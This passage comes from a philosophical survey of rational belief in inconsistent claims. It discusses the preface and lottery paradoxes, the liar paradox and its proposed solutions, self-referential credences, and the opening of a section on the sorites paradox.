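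Makinson admitted that this has a "perhaps unwelcome implication": to have a rational set of beliefs, the author must change some of them, although none of them is irrational on its own. He did not say which ones, and it is hard to see how he could have, so she knows that something is wrong with her position but not what to correct.

Makinson later became more willing to let the inconsistency stand. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he proposes two criteria for keeping a set of beliefs that we know to be inconsistent. The smallest inconsistent part of the set must be large, and removing the inconsistency must have significant drawbacks.

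An author has three ways to remove the inconsistency. She could stop believing that the book contains errors, but her experience tells her that it does. She could delete claims until she is confident that no errors remain, but very few claims would be left. If she has a credence of 0.97 in each claim and the claims are independent, her credence that two of them are both true is only 0.94, so if she wanted to be 95% sure that the book had no errors, it could contain only one claim. Or she could check everything again. Makinson recommends this, but only while the time and effort are bearable, since each round of checking will find fewer mistakes. After that, she may keep her inconsistent beliefs. He accepts that any exact minimum size for the set would be partly arbitrary.

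Meanwhile she should combine her beliefs sparingly. Makinson compares conjunction to compressing a digital image, which loses a little quality each time. The doubts about the claims can add up, as they do in any argument with several premises. If belief requires a credence of at least 0.95, an author with a credence of 0.99 in each claim can safely join any five of them, but not all hundred. If she joined all hundred to the claim in the preface, she would have a contradiction, from which classical logic lets her infer anything.

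Anita, who knows that exactly one of her hundred quiz answers is wrong, meets both criteria. She could become consistent by dropping any one of 101 beliefs, but she would probably drop a true one. So Makinson's later view permits much of what defenders of inconsistency want to allow, and it is not the strongest opposition to them.

### Ryan and Pollock

In her dissertation, *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), Sharon Ryan argued that we can rationally believe an inconsistent set of claims, but not one that we know to be inconsistent. This standard does not require us to check every belief against every other, which nobody can do. So someone who has never compared her beliefs about whales and mammals may be perfectly rational on Ryan's view, but Makinson's author, who knows about the inconsistency, is not.

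Ryan, in *The Epistemic Virtues of Consistency*, defends the view that rational beliefs must be consistent with what she calls the Avoid Falsity Principle. According to this principle, if you have good reason to believe each of several competing claims, but also good reason to believe that at least one of them is false, you are not justified in believing any of them. Claims compete when some piece of evidence calls them all into question together. In a lottery, knowing that one ticket will win calls into question every belief that a particular ticket will lose, but not your belief that you exist.

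Richard Foley had objected that views like this lead to scepticism. He argued that our evidence that a particular ticket will lose is at least as strong as our evidence that there is still furniture in the room we have just left, so if we may not believe that the ticket will lose, we may not believe that the furniture is still there. Ryan replies that we normally have no reason to think the furniture has gone. She then describes a case in which there is a reason. A therapist tells a couple that on one of the next million days the husband will, without warning, throw all the furniture out of the window. The furniture will almost certainly stay where it is on any given day, but Ryan thinks that the couple are no longer justified in believing of each day that it will stay, and that they should put up a warning sign for passers-by.

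Ryan also argues from knowledge. Almost everyone agrees that the holder of a losing lottery ticket does not know that it will lose. He may believe that it will, the belief is true, and defective evidence has not misled him, so he must lack justification. Foley's answer is that knowledge requires something more than rational belief and truth. Ryan's argument depends on the assumption that nothing other than justification could be missing.

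The principle is much less attractive outside lotteries. Ryan uses "good reason" to believe a claim to mean only that the evidence supports it more than its negation. If an author has a credence of 0.99 in each of 100 independent claims in her book, the probability of at least one error is 63%, so she has good reason to believe that the book contains an error. If the claims count as competing, the principle implies that she is not justified in believing any of them. In the quiz, where there is no doubt about the error, Anita would not be justified in believing any of her 100 answers. Ryan herself described an early version of the quiz, and did not think it was rational to keep the inconsistent beliefs.

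John Pollock's defence of consistency lets authors keep believing what they wrote. He held that equally good reasons for claims that cannot all be true cancel one another out, which he called collective defeat. This explains why we should not believe that any particular lottery ticket lost. But he thought the claims in a book were different. If you learn that 99 of 100 tickets lost, you can be certain that the remaining one won, whereas learning that 99 of a book's 100 claims are true gives you no new reason to doubt the remaining one, and may well lead you to trust it more. Pollock concluded that the author's reasons for her claims survive and defeat her reason for expecting an error.

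This is a real difference, but it disappears once the quizmaster tells Anita that exactly one of her answers is wrong. If she then learned that 99 were right, she could infer that the remaining one was wrong, just as in the lottery. So if her reasons for the answers are equally good, collective defeat would mean that she isn't justified in believing any of them.

### Smith's normic theory

Smith's normic theory of justification guarantees consistency. On this theory, roughly, you have justification for believing a claim if it is true in all the most normal possible worlds in which your evidence holds. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. In Smith's earlier work, a situation is less normal if it would need more explanation. If Vic's aunt writes that she saw him attack the guard, but he did not, there must be some explanation, such as a grudge or poor eyesight. If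 Vic happened to be the one prisoner in a hundred who stayed out of it, no special explanation is needed. So the letter can justify believing that Vic attacked the guard, but the statistics cannot.

Justified beliefs are then consistent. If you have justification for believing each of $p_1, \dots, p_n$, each of them is true in all the most normal worlds that fit your evidence. All of the claims are true in any one of those worlds, so they could all be true together. Their conjunction is also true in every such world, so conjunction closure holds too.

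In a fair lottery, it is just as normal for ticket 1 to win as for any other ticket. The most normal worlds therefore include some in which ticket 1 wins, so nobody is justified in believing that it lost. In the preface case, an error in the book would mean that some particular claim is false even though the author researched and checked it carefully. That would not be normal, so she is not justified in believing that there are errors. Smith would therefore have her write only that there are probably errors, which is humble enough and leaves her beliefs consistent.

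However, the theory's conjunction closure has the awkward consequence that an author who is justified in believing every claim in her book is also justified in believing that it contains no errors. If she has a credence of 0.97 in each of 100 independent claims, the probability that they are all true is less than 5%. She would then be justified in believing both "there are no errors in this book" and "there are probably errors in this book". Smith can answer that justification doesn't depend on probability in his theory, and that this is why he gets the lottery right. But that answer doesn't weaken Christensen's complaint that it would be arrogant of her to believe that hers is the first such book without mistakes.

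### Which answers lose their justification

Smith cannot say the same about the quiz, because the quizmaster's word justifies Anita in believing outright that one answer is wrong. If justified beliefs are always consistent, she must have lost her justification for at least one answer. Smith's principle of differential defeat is meant to determine which. Under this principle, if you have justification for each of several claims and then learn only that at least one of them is false, you lose your justification for the claims that were least justified beforehand and keep it for the rest.

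Anita has learned something more specific, that exactly one answer is wrong, so Smith applies the principle indirectly:

1. If Anita has justification for an answer, she also has justification for whatever follows from it. "Sacramento is the capital of California" entails that her Sacramento answer is not her only mistake.
2. So before the announcement she has justification for 100 claims of the form "this answer is not my only mistake".
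3. The announcement implies that one of these 100 claims is false.
4. By differential defeat, she loses her justification for whichever of them were least justified.
5. She also loses her justification for the corresponding answers, because an answer can't be justified if something that follows from it is not.

A weakly supported answer can stay justified despite this if it is linked to another, like the two Anita took from the same half-remembered book. She has strong evidence that neither of those is her *only* mistake, so she keeps her justification for both, and may instead lose it for a better-supported answer that is not linked to another. If all the answers are independent and equally well supported, she loses her justification for all of them, which Dutant and Littlejohn regard as a serious problem for the theory.

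Smith nevertheless agrees that Anita should keep all 100 answers. To allow for this, he distinguishes justified belief from rational belief, and he supports the distinction with a case that doesn't involve inconsistency.

Anita knows that one of the two men in a room always lies and the other always tells the truth. A reliable friend has told her that the man on the right is the truth-teller. She then overhears someone ask him whether the other man would claim to be the truth-teller, and he answers no. But a truth-teller and a liar would both claim to be the truth-teller, so the correct answer is yes, and only the liar would answer no.

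Anita's evidence now shows that her friend was wrong, so her belief is no longer justified. Any plausible theory of justification, including one based on probability, has this result. But she needs time to work it out. If she dropped the belief immediately, she would be acting on a hunch. If someone demanded an answer at once, she should still point to the man on the right. For a short while, her belief is rational without being justified. It doesn't fit the evidence, which justification requires, but it is still the best option available to her, and that can be enough to make it rational.

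Smith thinks Anita is in a similar position after the quiz. If she gives up all her answers, or a random selection of them, she will almost certainly abandon some that are still justified, with no good reason for abandoning any particular one. If she keeps them all, she will have at least one unjustified belief. On this view, consistency matters, but it doesn't automatically outweigh the duty not to abandon well-supported beliefs for bad reasons.

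This concession weakens the quiz as an argument against consistent justification, but it also gives up the claim that a rational person never knowingly has inconsistent beliefs. Declan Smithies takes a harder line in *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence*, arguing that evidence never supports incoherent beliefs. He explains our contrary intuitions by distinguishing what ideal rationality requires from what we can expect of people with limited abilities. Smith doubts that this distinction helps in the case of the two men. Someone who could do the logic instantly would never face Anita's problem, so we cannot ask what that person would do about it.

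### Keeping an inconsistency while still inquiring

Smith and his opponents agree about what Anita should do when the quizmaster speaks, but not about what she should do afterwards. Smith uses Julia Staffel's distinction between terminal attitudes, which result from completed reasoning, and transitional attitudes, which are placeholders while the reasoning is still going on, like a detective's working theory. On the normic theory, Anita's answers should change from terminal to transitional when she hears about the mistake. If justification depends on probability, they should become more settled, because she now knows that 99 of them are right.

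Smith thinks we would feel some dissatisfaction in Anita's place, and that a person who felt none would be somewhat complacent. This seems right about a quiz, where the mistake is easy to find. Anita can ask which answer was wrong, or look a few of them up. Smith thinks this is a better use of her time than comparing her evidence for 100 answers, which she probably wouldn't finish before learning something new.

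A person who keeps an inconsistency on Smith's terms should remember that it is unresolved and look for evidence that would show which belief is mistaken. When she finds such evidence, she should give up that belief. Until then she may go on believing every claim in the set, and she would be wrong to drop one merely to make the set consistent.

It is less clear what happens when there is nothing left to investigate. John MacFarlane also thinks that the author of the preface falls short and should collect more evidence, but Lissia and Sprenger reply that a historian may have read every surviving source. Our philosopher with thirty views is in much the same situation, since she has no quizmaster to ask, and her placeholders may have to last for the rest of her career. By then it would be hard to tell her from someone who regards their own inconsistent beliefs as settled, except that she would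 still welcome a new argument.

Smith's reply also depends on Anita being unable to tell how well supported her answers are. He concedes that if she correctly worked out that they were independent and equally justified, she would have to give them all up. In Littlejohn's visitors' book example, equally trustworthy friends each write down a fact, and the last one reports a mistake among the earlier entries. The reader comes close to knowing from the start that the entries are independent and equally justified. The theory then seems to require the reader to give up belief in all of them, the sceptical result Smith wanted to avoid.

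### Whether the beliefs really conflict

Some philosophers try to show that the author has no inconsistent beliefs to excuse. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the preface paradox*, argues that ordinary minds are fragmented. People have several partial systems of belief, which guide them in different situations and which they often fail to combine. For example, someone learns that bad weather has closed the university, sets off for the gym, and realises only at the door that the weather has closed it too. He already had all the beliefs he needed to work this out, but had not put them together.

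Lai then argues that the author has no rational beliefs that are inconsistent, whether her mind is fragmented or unified. If it is fragmented, a requirement that all her beliefs be consistent does not apply to her, because it assumes a single system. If it is unified, with every claim and its grounds in view at once, she has no reason to believe that there is an error.

Neither half of this argument applies to the quiz. Anita can think about the quizmaster's announcement as she reads each line of her answer sheet, so her beliefs aren't in separate compartments. Fragmentation is a good explanation of why people overlook inconsistencies, but Anita has noticed hers. A perfect memory would also give her no reason to doubt the quizmaster. The argument is doubtful as an account of the preface too. Even if the requirement of consistency doesn't apply to the author, her beliefs still can't all be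 true. And if she remembers exactly why she believes each claim, she can also remember being just as sure of claims that turned out to be false.

In *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, Clarke reaches a similar conclusion from sensitivism, the view that what a person believes depends on the context. When the author thinks about one claim, she ignores the possibility that it is false. When she writes the preface, she takes such possibilities seriously, so there is no context in which she believes both the preface and every claim in the book. Anita is again harder to explain, because she can say in the same sentence that Sacramento is the capital and that one of her answers is wrong, and she seems to mean both.

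Another approach is to deny that a high credence is always enough for belief. Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps conjunction closure by requiring that all of a person's beliefs follow from a single strongest one. As Lissia and Sprenger describe it, the author then believes that some large number of her claims are true, but doesn't believe any particular claim. Anita could likewise believe that 99 of her answers are right without believing that Sacramento is the capital of California. Her beliefs would be consistent, but she would no longer believe the individual answers that we wanted her to keep.

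Lissia and Sprenger instead keep the rule that a high enough credence is sufficient for belief, but restrict the rules for combining beliefs. Someone who believes A and believes B may infer "A and B" only if she does not already believe it is false. They restrict modus ponens in the same way. Anita can therefore start combining her answers, but must stop before she reaches a combination she believes is false. With a threshold of 0.95, she must believe that any combination of 96 or more answers is false, since its probability is at most 0.04.

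This proposal gives the right verdict on the quiz, because Anita keeps all her answers and believes the quizmaster without ever deriving a contradiction. But her 101 beliefs still cannot all be true, so the proposal limits what follows from the inconsistency without removing it. Oddly, a person who reasons this way can also never suspend judgement about a combination of her beliefs, as Lissia and Sprenger prove. Anita has to believe or disbelieve that her first 50 answers are all correct, although the probability is exactly one half if each answer is equally likely to be the mistake.

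A last possibility is that philosophers do not believe their own views. Zach Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019), argues that it is often unreasonable to believe one's own answer to a controversial question, because equally capable philosophers disagree about almost all of them. But a philosopher can still sincerely hold the view she finds most convincing when she sets the disagreement aside, and philosophy may go better if she does.

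Suppose a team of five decides on the answer to a logic problem by majority vote, and each member has a 70% chance of solving it. The majority will be right about 84% of the time if they vote independently, but only 70% of the time if the other four always copy the first voter. Each member therefore helps the team by voting for her own solution, even if the other votes have made her doubt it.

Will Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement* (2018), describes a similar attitude. To endorse a theory is to commit to it for the purposes of research, by developing it, arguing for it and defending it against objections. A researcher can rationally endorse a theory without believing it, because a field makes better progress when its members pursue different theories.

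The idea of endorsement does not help with Anita's case, because she simply believes that Sacramento is the capital of California. If we said that she only endorses it, we would have to say the same of most of what she learned at school. The idea fits the philosopher much better. She could endorse her thirty views while believing only that at least one of them is false, and then her beliefs would not conflict. It probably does not fit all thirty views equally well, since someone who thinks that it is sometimes right to lie may well believe it and act on it. But she would say that people have free will whether she believed it or only endorsed it, so we cannot tell from her thirty-one answers alone whether her beliefs are inconsistent.

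## The liar paradox: a few compelling claims that cannot all be true

Makinson's author and Anita can defend their inconsistent beliefs because there are so many of them. The liar paradox needs only three claims to produce a contradiction, and each seems obvious once we understand it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* attributes the oldest version to Eubulides of Miletus, who asked whether a man who says that he is lying speaks truly. According to a Greek poem, supposedly from his gravestone, Philetas of Kos died because of the puzzle.

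### Deriving the contradiction

Let L be the name of the sentence "L is not true". The three claims are:

- L exists and is a meaningful sentence.
- The truth principle holds: "S" is true exactly when S. For example, "Snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white.
- Classical logic is correct.

The contradiction follows in seven steps.

1. L is the sentence "L is not true".
2. By the truth principle, "L is not true" is true exactly when L is not true.
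3. So L is true exactly when L is not true.
4. By the law of excluded middle, which is part of classical logic, either L is true or L is not true.
5. Suppose L is true. By step 3 it is also not true.
6. Suppose L is not true. By step 3 it is also true.
7. Either way, L is both true and not true.

*Paradox and Belief* (Caie 2011) points out that rejecting the law of excluded middle is not enough to escape the paradox. If we suppose that L is true, step 3 leads to a contradiction, so we can conclude that L is not true. But it then follows from step 3 that L is true. Intuitionists, who reject excluded middle but accept this kind of proof by contradiction, therefore still face the paradox.

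It is also hard to deny that L exists. Anyone can give the name "Jack" to the sentence "Jack is not true", and a theorem called the diagonal lemma guarantees that similar sentences exist in any language that can express elementary arithmetic. Banning sentences that refer to themselves would not prevent the paradox. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox*, Max says "Agnes' claim is true" and Agnes says "Max's claim is not true". Neither sentence refers to itself, but what Max said is true exactly when it is not true.

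### Why the preface defence does not carry over

A coherent reasoner cannot have a credence above 2/3 in all three claims, and 2/3 is too low for belief on any threshold we have considered. Easwaran's scoring also rules out believing all three, because doing so scores at most 2 − 19 = −17 with the points we used for Anita's quiz.

One could try to raise the limit by dividing classical logic into its separate rules. Caie lists eight places where someone might object to the derivation, and eight assumptions could all have a credence of 7/8, or 0.875, which would pass a threshold of 0.85. But a person would then have to doubt the rule that lets us infer "A and B" from A and B as much as she doubts the truth principle, and Caie knows of no general solution that rejects that rule. He takes only five of the eight objections seriously. If she doubts only the five assumptions they target, the limit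 is 0.8.

So anyone who wants to keep believing all three claims needs an argument that does not depend on each claim being very probable. Most philosophers have tried to reject one of the claims instead.

### Restricting the truth principle

In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski proposed dividing language into levels. Sentences at the lowest level do not mention truth. Sentences at each higher level can describe those below as true or not true, but not those at their own level. L then cannot arise, and classical logic survives. This works well for the artificial languages of mathematics, but English seems to have only one word "true", and Max and Agnes would each have to be speaking at a higher level than the other, which is impossible.

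Saul Kripke showed in 1975 how a language could have a single word "true" that applies to its own sentences. In Caie's presentation of the construction, a sentence can have the value 1 (true), 0 (false) or 1/2 (neither). At the first stage, every sentence of the form "'S' is true" has the value 1/2. "Snow is white" has the value 1 because of facts about snow, so at the second stage "'Snow is white' is true" also gets the value 1. At later stages, more sentences change from 1/2 to 1 or 0 and then keep that value, until nothing more changes. From then on, "'S' is true" always has the same value as S.

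Negation turns a value of $x$ into $1 - x$. Since L is the negation of "L is true", and the two must have the same value,

$$x = 1 - x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Kripke's construction explains well what is wrong with L, which is that its truth never depends on anything except truth. But the resulting logic is much weaker. "A or B" takes the higher of the values of A and B, so "L is true or L is not true" has the value 1/2. The truth principle also has the value 1/2 when applied to L. Even "if L is true, then L is true" has the value 1/2 if we read it, as logicians often do, as "either L is not true or L is true".

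We can restore classical logic by counting every sentence with the value 1/2 as not true. Caie shows that we may then infer S from "'S' is true", but not always the reverse. The result is consistent but uncomfortable, because its supporters assert a sentence while denying that it is true. They say that L is not true, and "L is not true" is L itself.

### Blaming the concept of truth

Matti Eklund and Kevin Scharp argue that the ordinary concept of truth is inconsistent. On Eklund's view, anyone who understands the word "true" feels drawn to accept the truth principle for every sentence, although it has exceptions. This explains why the paradox is so gripping, and why no restricted version of the principle seems to be what we meant by "true". It does not follow that we should have inconsistent beliefs. We can feel drawn to the unrestricted principle without believing it, just as someone who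 knows that two lines in a visual illusion are equally long can still see one as longer without believing that it is.

However, we cannot tell from this diagnosis which uses of the truth principle are safe. For theoretical purposes, Scharp replaces truth with two concepts. From S we may infer that "S" is *ascending true*, and from the claim that "S" is *descending true* we may infer S. An ordinary sentence is ascending true if and only if it is descending true. Now let D be the sentence "D is not descending true". If D were descending true, we could infer that it was not, so it is not. That is what D means, so we may infer D, and then that D is ascending true. We cannot go on to derive a contradiction, because nothing lets us infer that D is descending true.

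Scharp's proposal keeps classical logic, but it requires us to rework whatever we used truth for. For example, philosophers explain valid arguments as those that preserve truth, and many explain a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it would be true. They would have to decide in each case which replacement for truth to use.

### Accepting the contradiction

Graham Priest accepts the derivation's conclusion that L is both true and not true, which lets him keep both the law of excluded middle and the truth principle for every sentence. In classical logic, accepting this contradiction would commit him to every claim, by a rule called explosion. From "L is true" we can infer "L is true or the Moon is made of cheese". Since L is also not true, we can rule out the first half and conclude that the Moon is made of cheese.

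The last step is invalid in Priest's Logic of Paradox. In this logic, a sentence can be true only, false only, or both true and false. A sentence that is true only or both counts as at least true, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are. In the table, B is a sentence that is false only, such as the one about the Moon.

| A | Not A | A or B |
|---|---|---|
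| True only | False only | True only |
| Both | Both | Both |
| False only | True only | False only |

In the middle row, "not A" and "A or B" are both at least true, but B is false only. So we cannot infer B from them, and the contradiction does not let us derive the claim about the Moon.

But we rely on this kind of inference constantly. If the keys are in the coat or on the table, and they are not in the coat, we look on the table. Because of the middle row, modus ponens also fails if "if A, then B" means "not A, or B". Priest can reply that both inferences are safe on subjects where there are no true contradictions, and we don't expect any about where keys are. But we then need a way to tell which subjects are safe, and many philosophers find true contradictions harder to believe in than any restriction on the truth principle.

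### The revenge problem

A solution to the liar usually puts L in a special category, such as "defective", and exempts sentences in that category from the truth principle. But a new sentence about the category can recreate the paradox, which philosophers call revenge. Let R be the sentence "R is either defective or not true". If R is not defective, the truth principle applies to it, so R is true exactly when it is not true. This is a contradiction, so R must be defective. It follows that R is either defective or not true, which is R itself. The solution's supporters have therefore proved a sentence they regard as defective. Bacon (2014) argues in *Can The Classical Logician Avoid The Revenge Paradoxes?* that this will happen to any theory that keeps classical logic and deals with the liar by sorting sentences into good and bad.

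For Kripke, a defective sentence is one with the value 1/2. His construction avoids R only because the language it describes cannot express "has the value 1/2". We just expressed it, but we used a richer language to talk about a poorer one. That is very close to Tarski's hierarchy, which Kripke had hoped to do without.

Revenge paradoxes raise a different problem for Priest. Let P be the sentence "P is false only". If P is true, then it is false only, so it is not true. Priest can accept P as another true contradiction, and because he rejects explosion, this does not commit him to every other claim. But if a sentence can be both "false only" and true, Priest cannot rule out a claim just by calling it false only. Defenders of his view usually answer that rejecting a claim is a different act from asserting that it is false. They may be right, but then we cannot tell what they reject from their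 assertions alone.

### What to believe without a solution

Most people have no solution to the paradox that they can defend, and Frances (2022), in *The Epistemic Consequences of Paradox*, argues that this should trouble them more than it does. When a few highly intuitive claims appear to entail a contradiction, he sees four possibilities. One of the claims may be untrue, the claims may contain a hidden ambiguity so that the derivation does not really apply to them, an elementary rule of logic may fail, or the contradiction may be true. Each would be a great surprise, yet one must be right. In his 2021 article *Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense*, he calls the liar paradox perfectly suited to this argument.

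Frances concludes that philosophers have been badly wrong about language, logic, truth or ordinary facts, and that they do not know which. A wise philosopher should therefore suspend judgement on an enormous number of claims, including many that seem certain. She also should not adopt a solution just because it looks best so far. Frances thinks the published arguments about the sorites paradox, another very old puzzle, favour one solution, but he sees no good reason to trust that they favour the right one.

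The warning about favourite solutions seems right. The wider conclusion is more doubtful, because the truth principle could fail for L and similar sentences but still hold for "snow is white". Liao argues in *Paradox and Theoretical Viability* that the liar disrupts reasoning about truth but leaves everyday reasoning, mathematics and much of science unaffected. Frances could reply that people who were wrong about something so basic should trust their judgement less in general. That gives us a reason to be less sure of other very general principles, but little reason to doubt that Paris is in France.

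A more modest course would be to suspend judgement only on the claims that produce the contradiction. A person could also doubt some of these claims more than others. She might have a credence of 0.95 that L is a meaningful sentence, 0.6 that classical logic is correct and 0.45 that the truth principle holds without exception. These add up to 2, the highest total that is coherent for three claims that cannot all be true. Her credences convey more than a refusal to answer because they show which claims she doubts most, although nobody should take the exact numbers very seriously.

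She might instead keep all three claims and limit what she infers from them. Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor described a way of doing this in 1970. She would take every consistent set of her premises that would become inconsistent if she added any of the others, and draw conclusions from each set separately. If she accepts the three liar claims and also that Paris is in France, there are three such sets, each containing the claim about Paris and two of the liar claims.

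On a strict version of the method, she may accept only what follows from all three sets. She can still conclude that Paris is in France, because the contradiction doesn't affect that conclusion, but she can't conclude any of the liar claims, because each is missing from one set. The strict version would even rule out Anita's individual quiz answers, leaving her with conclusions such as "at least one of my first two answers is right". On a lenient version, a conclusion has to follow from only one set. Someone who holds the three liar claims can then keep them all, but must also accept the negation of each, since any two of them entail that the third is false.

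Both versions also need a logic to decide which sets of claims are consistent, and classical logic is one of the claims in dispute. In a weaker logic, the other claims might not lead to a contradiction.

Anita has good reason to keep her answers, because she would lose 99 true beliefs by giving them all up. Someone who stops believing the unrestricted liar claims loses at most two true beliefs, and can still use the truth principle for ordinary sentences. The person with credences of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.45 therefore seems to be in the best position. She believes that L is a meaningful sentence, suspends judgement on the other two claims, and can rely on both as working assumptions wherever the liar paradox does not arise.

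### Why probability is not a neutral judge

The usual laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every truth of classical logic, including "L is true or L is not true". Someone who doubts excluded middle therefore breaks those laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes work by Robbie Williams on what should replace them if classical logic is wrong. Williams argues that, in a logic with Kripke's three values, the ideal credence in a sentence that is neither true nor false is 0. The most accurate credences then obey modified laws, which allow a credence of 0 in both L and its negation.

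We can apply the same approach to Priest's logic by treating a sentence that is both true and false as true. Someone certain of one logic, and of what it implies about L, would then have very different credences from someone equally certain of another.

| Logic | Credence in L | Credence in "not L" | Credence in "L or not L" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | $x$ | $1 - x$ | 1 |
| Kripke's three values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
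| Priest's Logic of Paradox | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that someone has a credence of 0.6 in classical logic and 0.4 in Kripke's. If she averages the two verdicts on "L or not L", she gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. A bettor who trusts classical logic will buy a ticket from her for 60 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, expecting a guaranteed profit of 40 cents. She can answer that the ticket may never pay. De Finetti's test doesn't show that she is irrational unless we already know that every such bet has a winner.

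The 2/3 limit comes from the same classical laws. It is a good guide for people who accept them, but it cannot prove that someone who doubts classical logic has made a mistake.

### A case where incoherent credences are more accurate

Caie went further in 2013, arguing that incoherent credences can be rational even if classical logic is correct. His argument uses a relative of the liar, the sentence Q, which says "Alice's credence in Q is below 0.5". Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts an example by Hilary Greaves to show that the same problem can arise without self-referential sentences. Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will get the promotion is below 0.5, and she is bad at hiding what she believes.

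Let $x$ be Alice's credence in Q and $y$ her credence in its negation. We can measure her inaccuracy by squared error, where the ideal credence is 1 in a truth and 0 in a falsehood. If $x$ is below 0.5, Q is true, and otherwise it is false. Her total error is therefore

$$(1-x)^2 + y^2 \;\text{ if } x < 0.5, \qquad x^2 + (1-y)^2 \;\text{ if } x \ge 0.5.$$

Coherence requires $y = 1 - x$, which makes her error $2(1-x)^2$ in the first case and $2x^2$ in the second. Her error is then at least 0.5 in either case, but incoherent credences can make it lower.

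| Credence in Q | Credence in "not Q" | Coherent? | Is Q true? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | No | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes | No | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | No | 0.25 |

The last row has the lowest error that Alice can achieve. Caie argues that if rational credences are those that bring her closest to the truth, she should be certain that Q is false while having a credence of 0.5 that it is true.

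This seems to conflict with a theorem that, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate whatever happens. For Alice's 0.5 and 1, one such alternative is 0.25 and 0.75. Its error is 0.125 rather than 0.25 if Q is false, and 1.125 rather than 1.25 if Q is true. But if Alice lowered her credence in Q to 0.25, Q would become true, and her error would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. The theorem compares credences while holding the facts fixed, but here whether Q is true depends on her credence.

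According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein reply that beliefs and actions have different aims. We act to change the world, but our beliefs are supposed to fit it as it is. Alice should not choose a credence because of how her boss will respond, any more than she should believe something because she has been offered money to believe it. James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew concede more to Caie. They accept that the accuracy argument for coherence works only when our credences do not affect what they are about, though this condition still holds for almost everything people have opinions on.

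Campbell-Moore objects that in other cases Caie's test would require people to have negative credences, or different credences in two logically equivalent sentences, and that its results depend on how we measure inaccuracy. She suggests that Alice should judge possible credences by the ones she has now. If Alice is certain that Q is false, she will expect a credence of 0 in Q to be more accurate than 0.5. So, judging by her current credences, she should not keep the ones Caie recommends.

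This is a strong objection, but coherent credences have a similar problem. If Alice knows that her credence in Q is exactly 0.5, she can work out that Q is false, so 0.5 is too high. If she lowers it, Q becomes true and her credence is too low. Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that she should suspend judgement.

*Logical Induction* (2016) suggests another way out, with a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and revising them over time. The method can be applied to a sentence like Q that is about the probability the method will assign to it in future. It gives the sentence a very low probability on the assumption that this future probability will be exactly 0.5, but a probability of about 0.5 on the assumption that it will be extremely close to 0.5. Alice could likewise have a credence of about 0.5 in both Q and its negation, as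 long as she cannot tell which side of 0.5 her credence in Q falls on. Caie's incoherent credences would still have the lower error, but Alice would have no reason to be certain that Q is false unless she knew that her credence in it was at least 0.5.

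## The sorites paradox: many small steps to a false conclusion

The sorites paradox can be stated with many claims, like the preface, or with only a few, like the liar, which needs three. Eubulides, who posed the liar, usually gets credit for the sorites too. Its name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. "Heap" is a vague word, meaning it has borderline cases, such as piles that are neither clearly heaps nor clearly too small to be heaps.

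### A long form and a short form

Suppose that 1,001 grains of wheat, piled up, are clearly a heap. Taking away one grain surely can't change that. The long form of the paradox applies this thought one grain at a time:

- 1,001 grains make a heap.
- If 1,001 grains make a heap, then 1,000 grains do.
- If 1,000 grains make a heap, then 999 grains do.
- And so on, through 1,000 conditionals, to "If 2 grains make a heap, then 1 grain does".

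We can apply modus ponens 1,000 times to conclude that one grain makes a heap, which is false. So the opening claim, the 1,000 conditionals and "one grain does not make a heap" cannot all be true. The set is minimally inconsistent. If we drop any one conditional, the rest could all be true, because the pile could stop being a heap at that step.

The short form replaces the 1,000 conditionals with one general principle, that a heap with one grain removed is still a heap. This leaves three claims that cannot all be true, as in the liar paradox.

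We cannot resolve the paradox by accepting the conclusion, because the argument also works in the other direction. One grain does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that is not a heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out, anyone who accepted both arguments would have to say that every number of grains both makes a heap and does not. Peter Unger once accepted only the negative arguments and concluded that there are no heaps, no bald people and no rich people.

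### A thousand small doubts

Dorothy Edgington compared the long form to the preface paradox in 1996. Her treatment builds on the rule, due to Ernest Adams, that the doubt about a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the summed doubts about its premises. If we are certain that 1,001 grains make a heap and that one grain does not, our doubt about the conclusion is 1. So the doubts $d_1, \dots, d_{1000}$ about the conditionals must satisfy

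$$d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{1000} \ge 1.$$

If we spread the doubt evenly, each conditional can have a credence of 0.999 while the conclusion has a credence of 0. In practice the doubt would be concentrated in the middle. Suppose that 400 grains or more are clearly a heap and 200 or fewer are clearly not. Then 800 of the conditionals can have a credence of 1, and the 200 steps from 400 down to 200 can have 0.995 each, which still meets every threshold for belief we have used for the preface.

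Edgington applies the same arithmetic to what she calls verities, or degrees of closeness to clear truth. Suppose the verity of "$n$ grains make a heap" falls evenly from 1 at 400 grains to 0 at 200, so it is 0.5 at 300. If we read "if 300 grains make a heap, then 299 do" as denying that 300 grains make a heap and 299 do not, its verity is 0.995, because it falls short of 1 only by the drop of 0.005 between 300 and 299. Each step seems true because its verity is so close to 1, but 200 of these small drops take us from a truth to a falsehood.

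Verities obey the laws of probability, which gives sensible results for combined claims. "300 grains make a heap, but 301 do not" has a verity of 0, because if we decided to count 300 grains as a heap, we would have to count 301 as one too. Many other degree theories give a conjunction the lower of its two parts' values, which here is about 0.5, although the claim seems plainly false. Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington does not explain why verities should behave like probabilities, and try to derive this behaviour from how our concepts relate to one another.

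### Where the likeness to the preface fails

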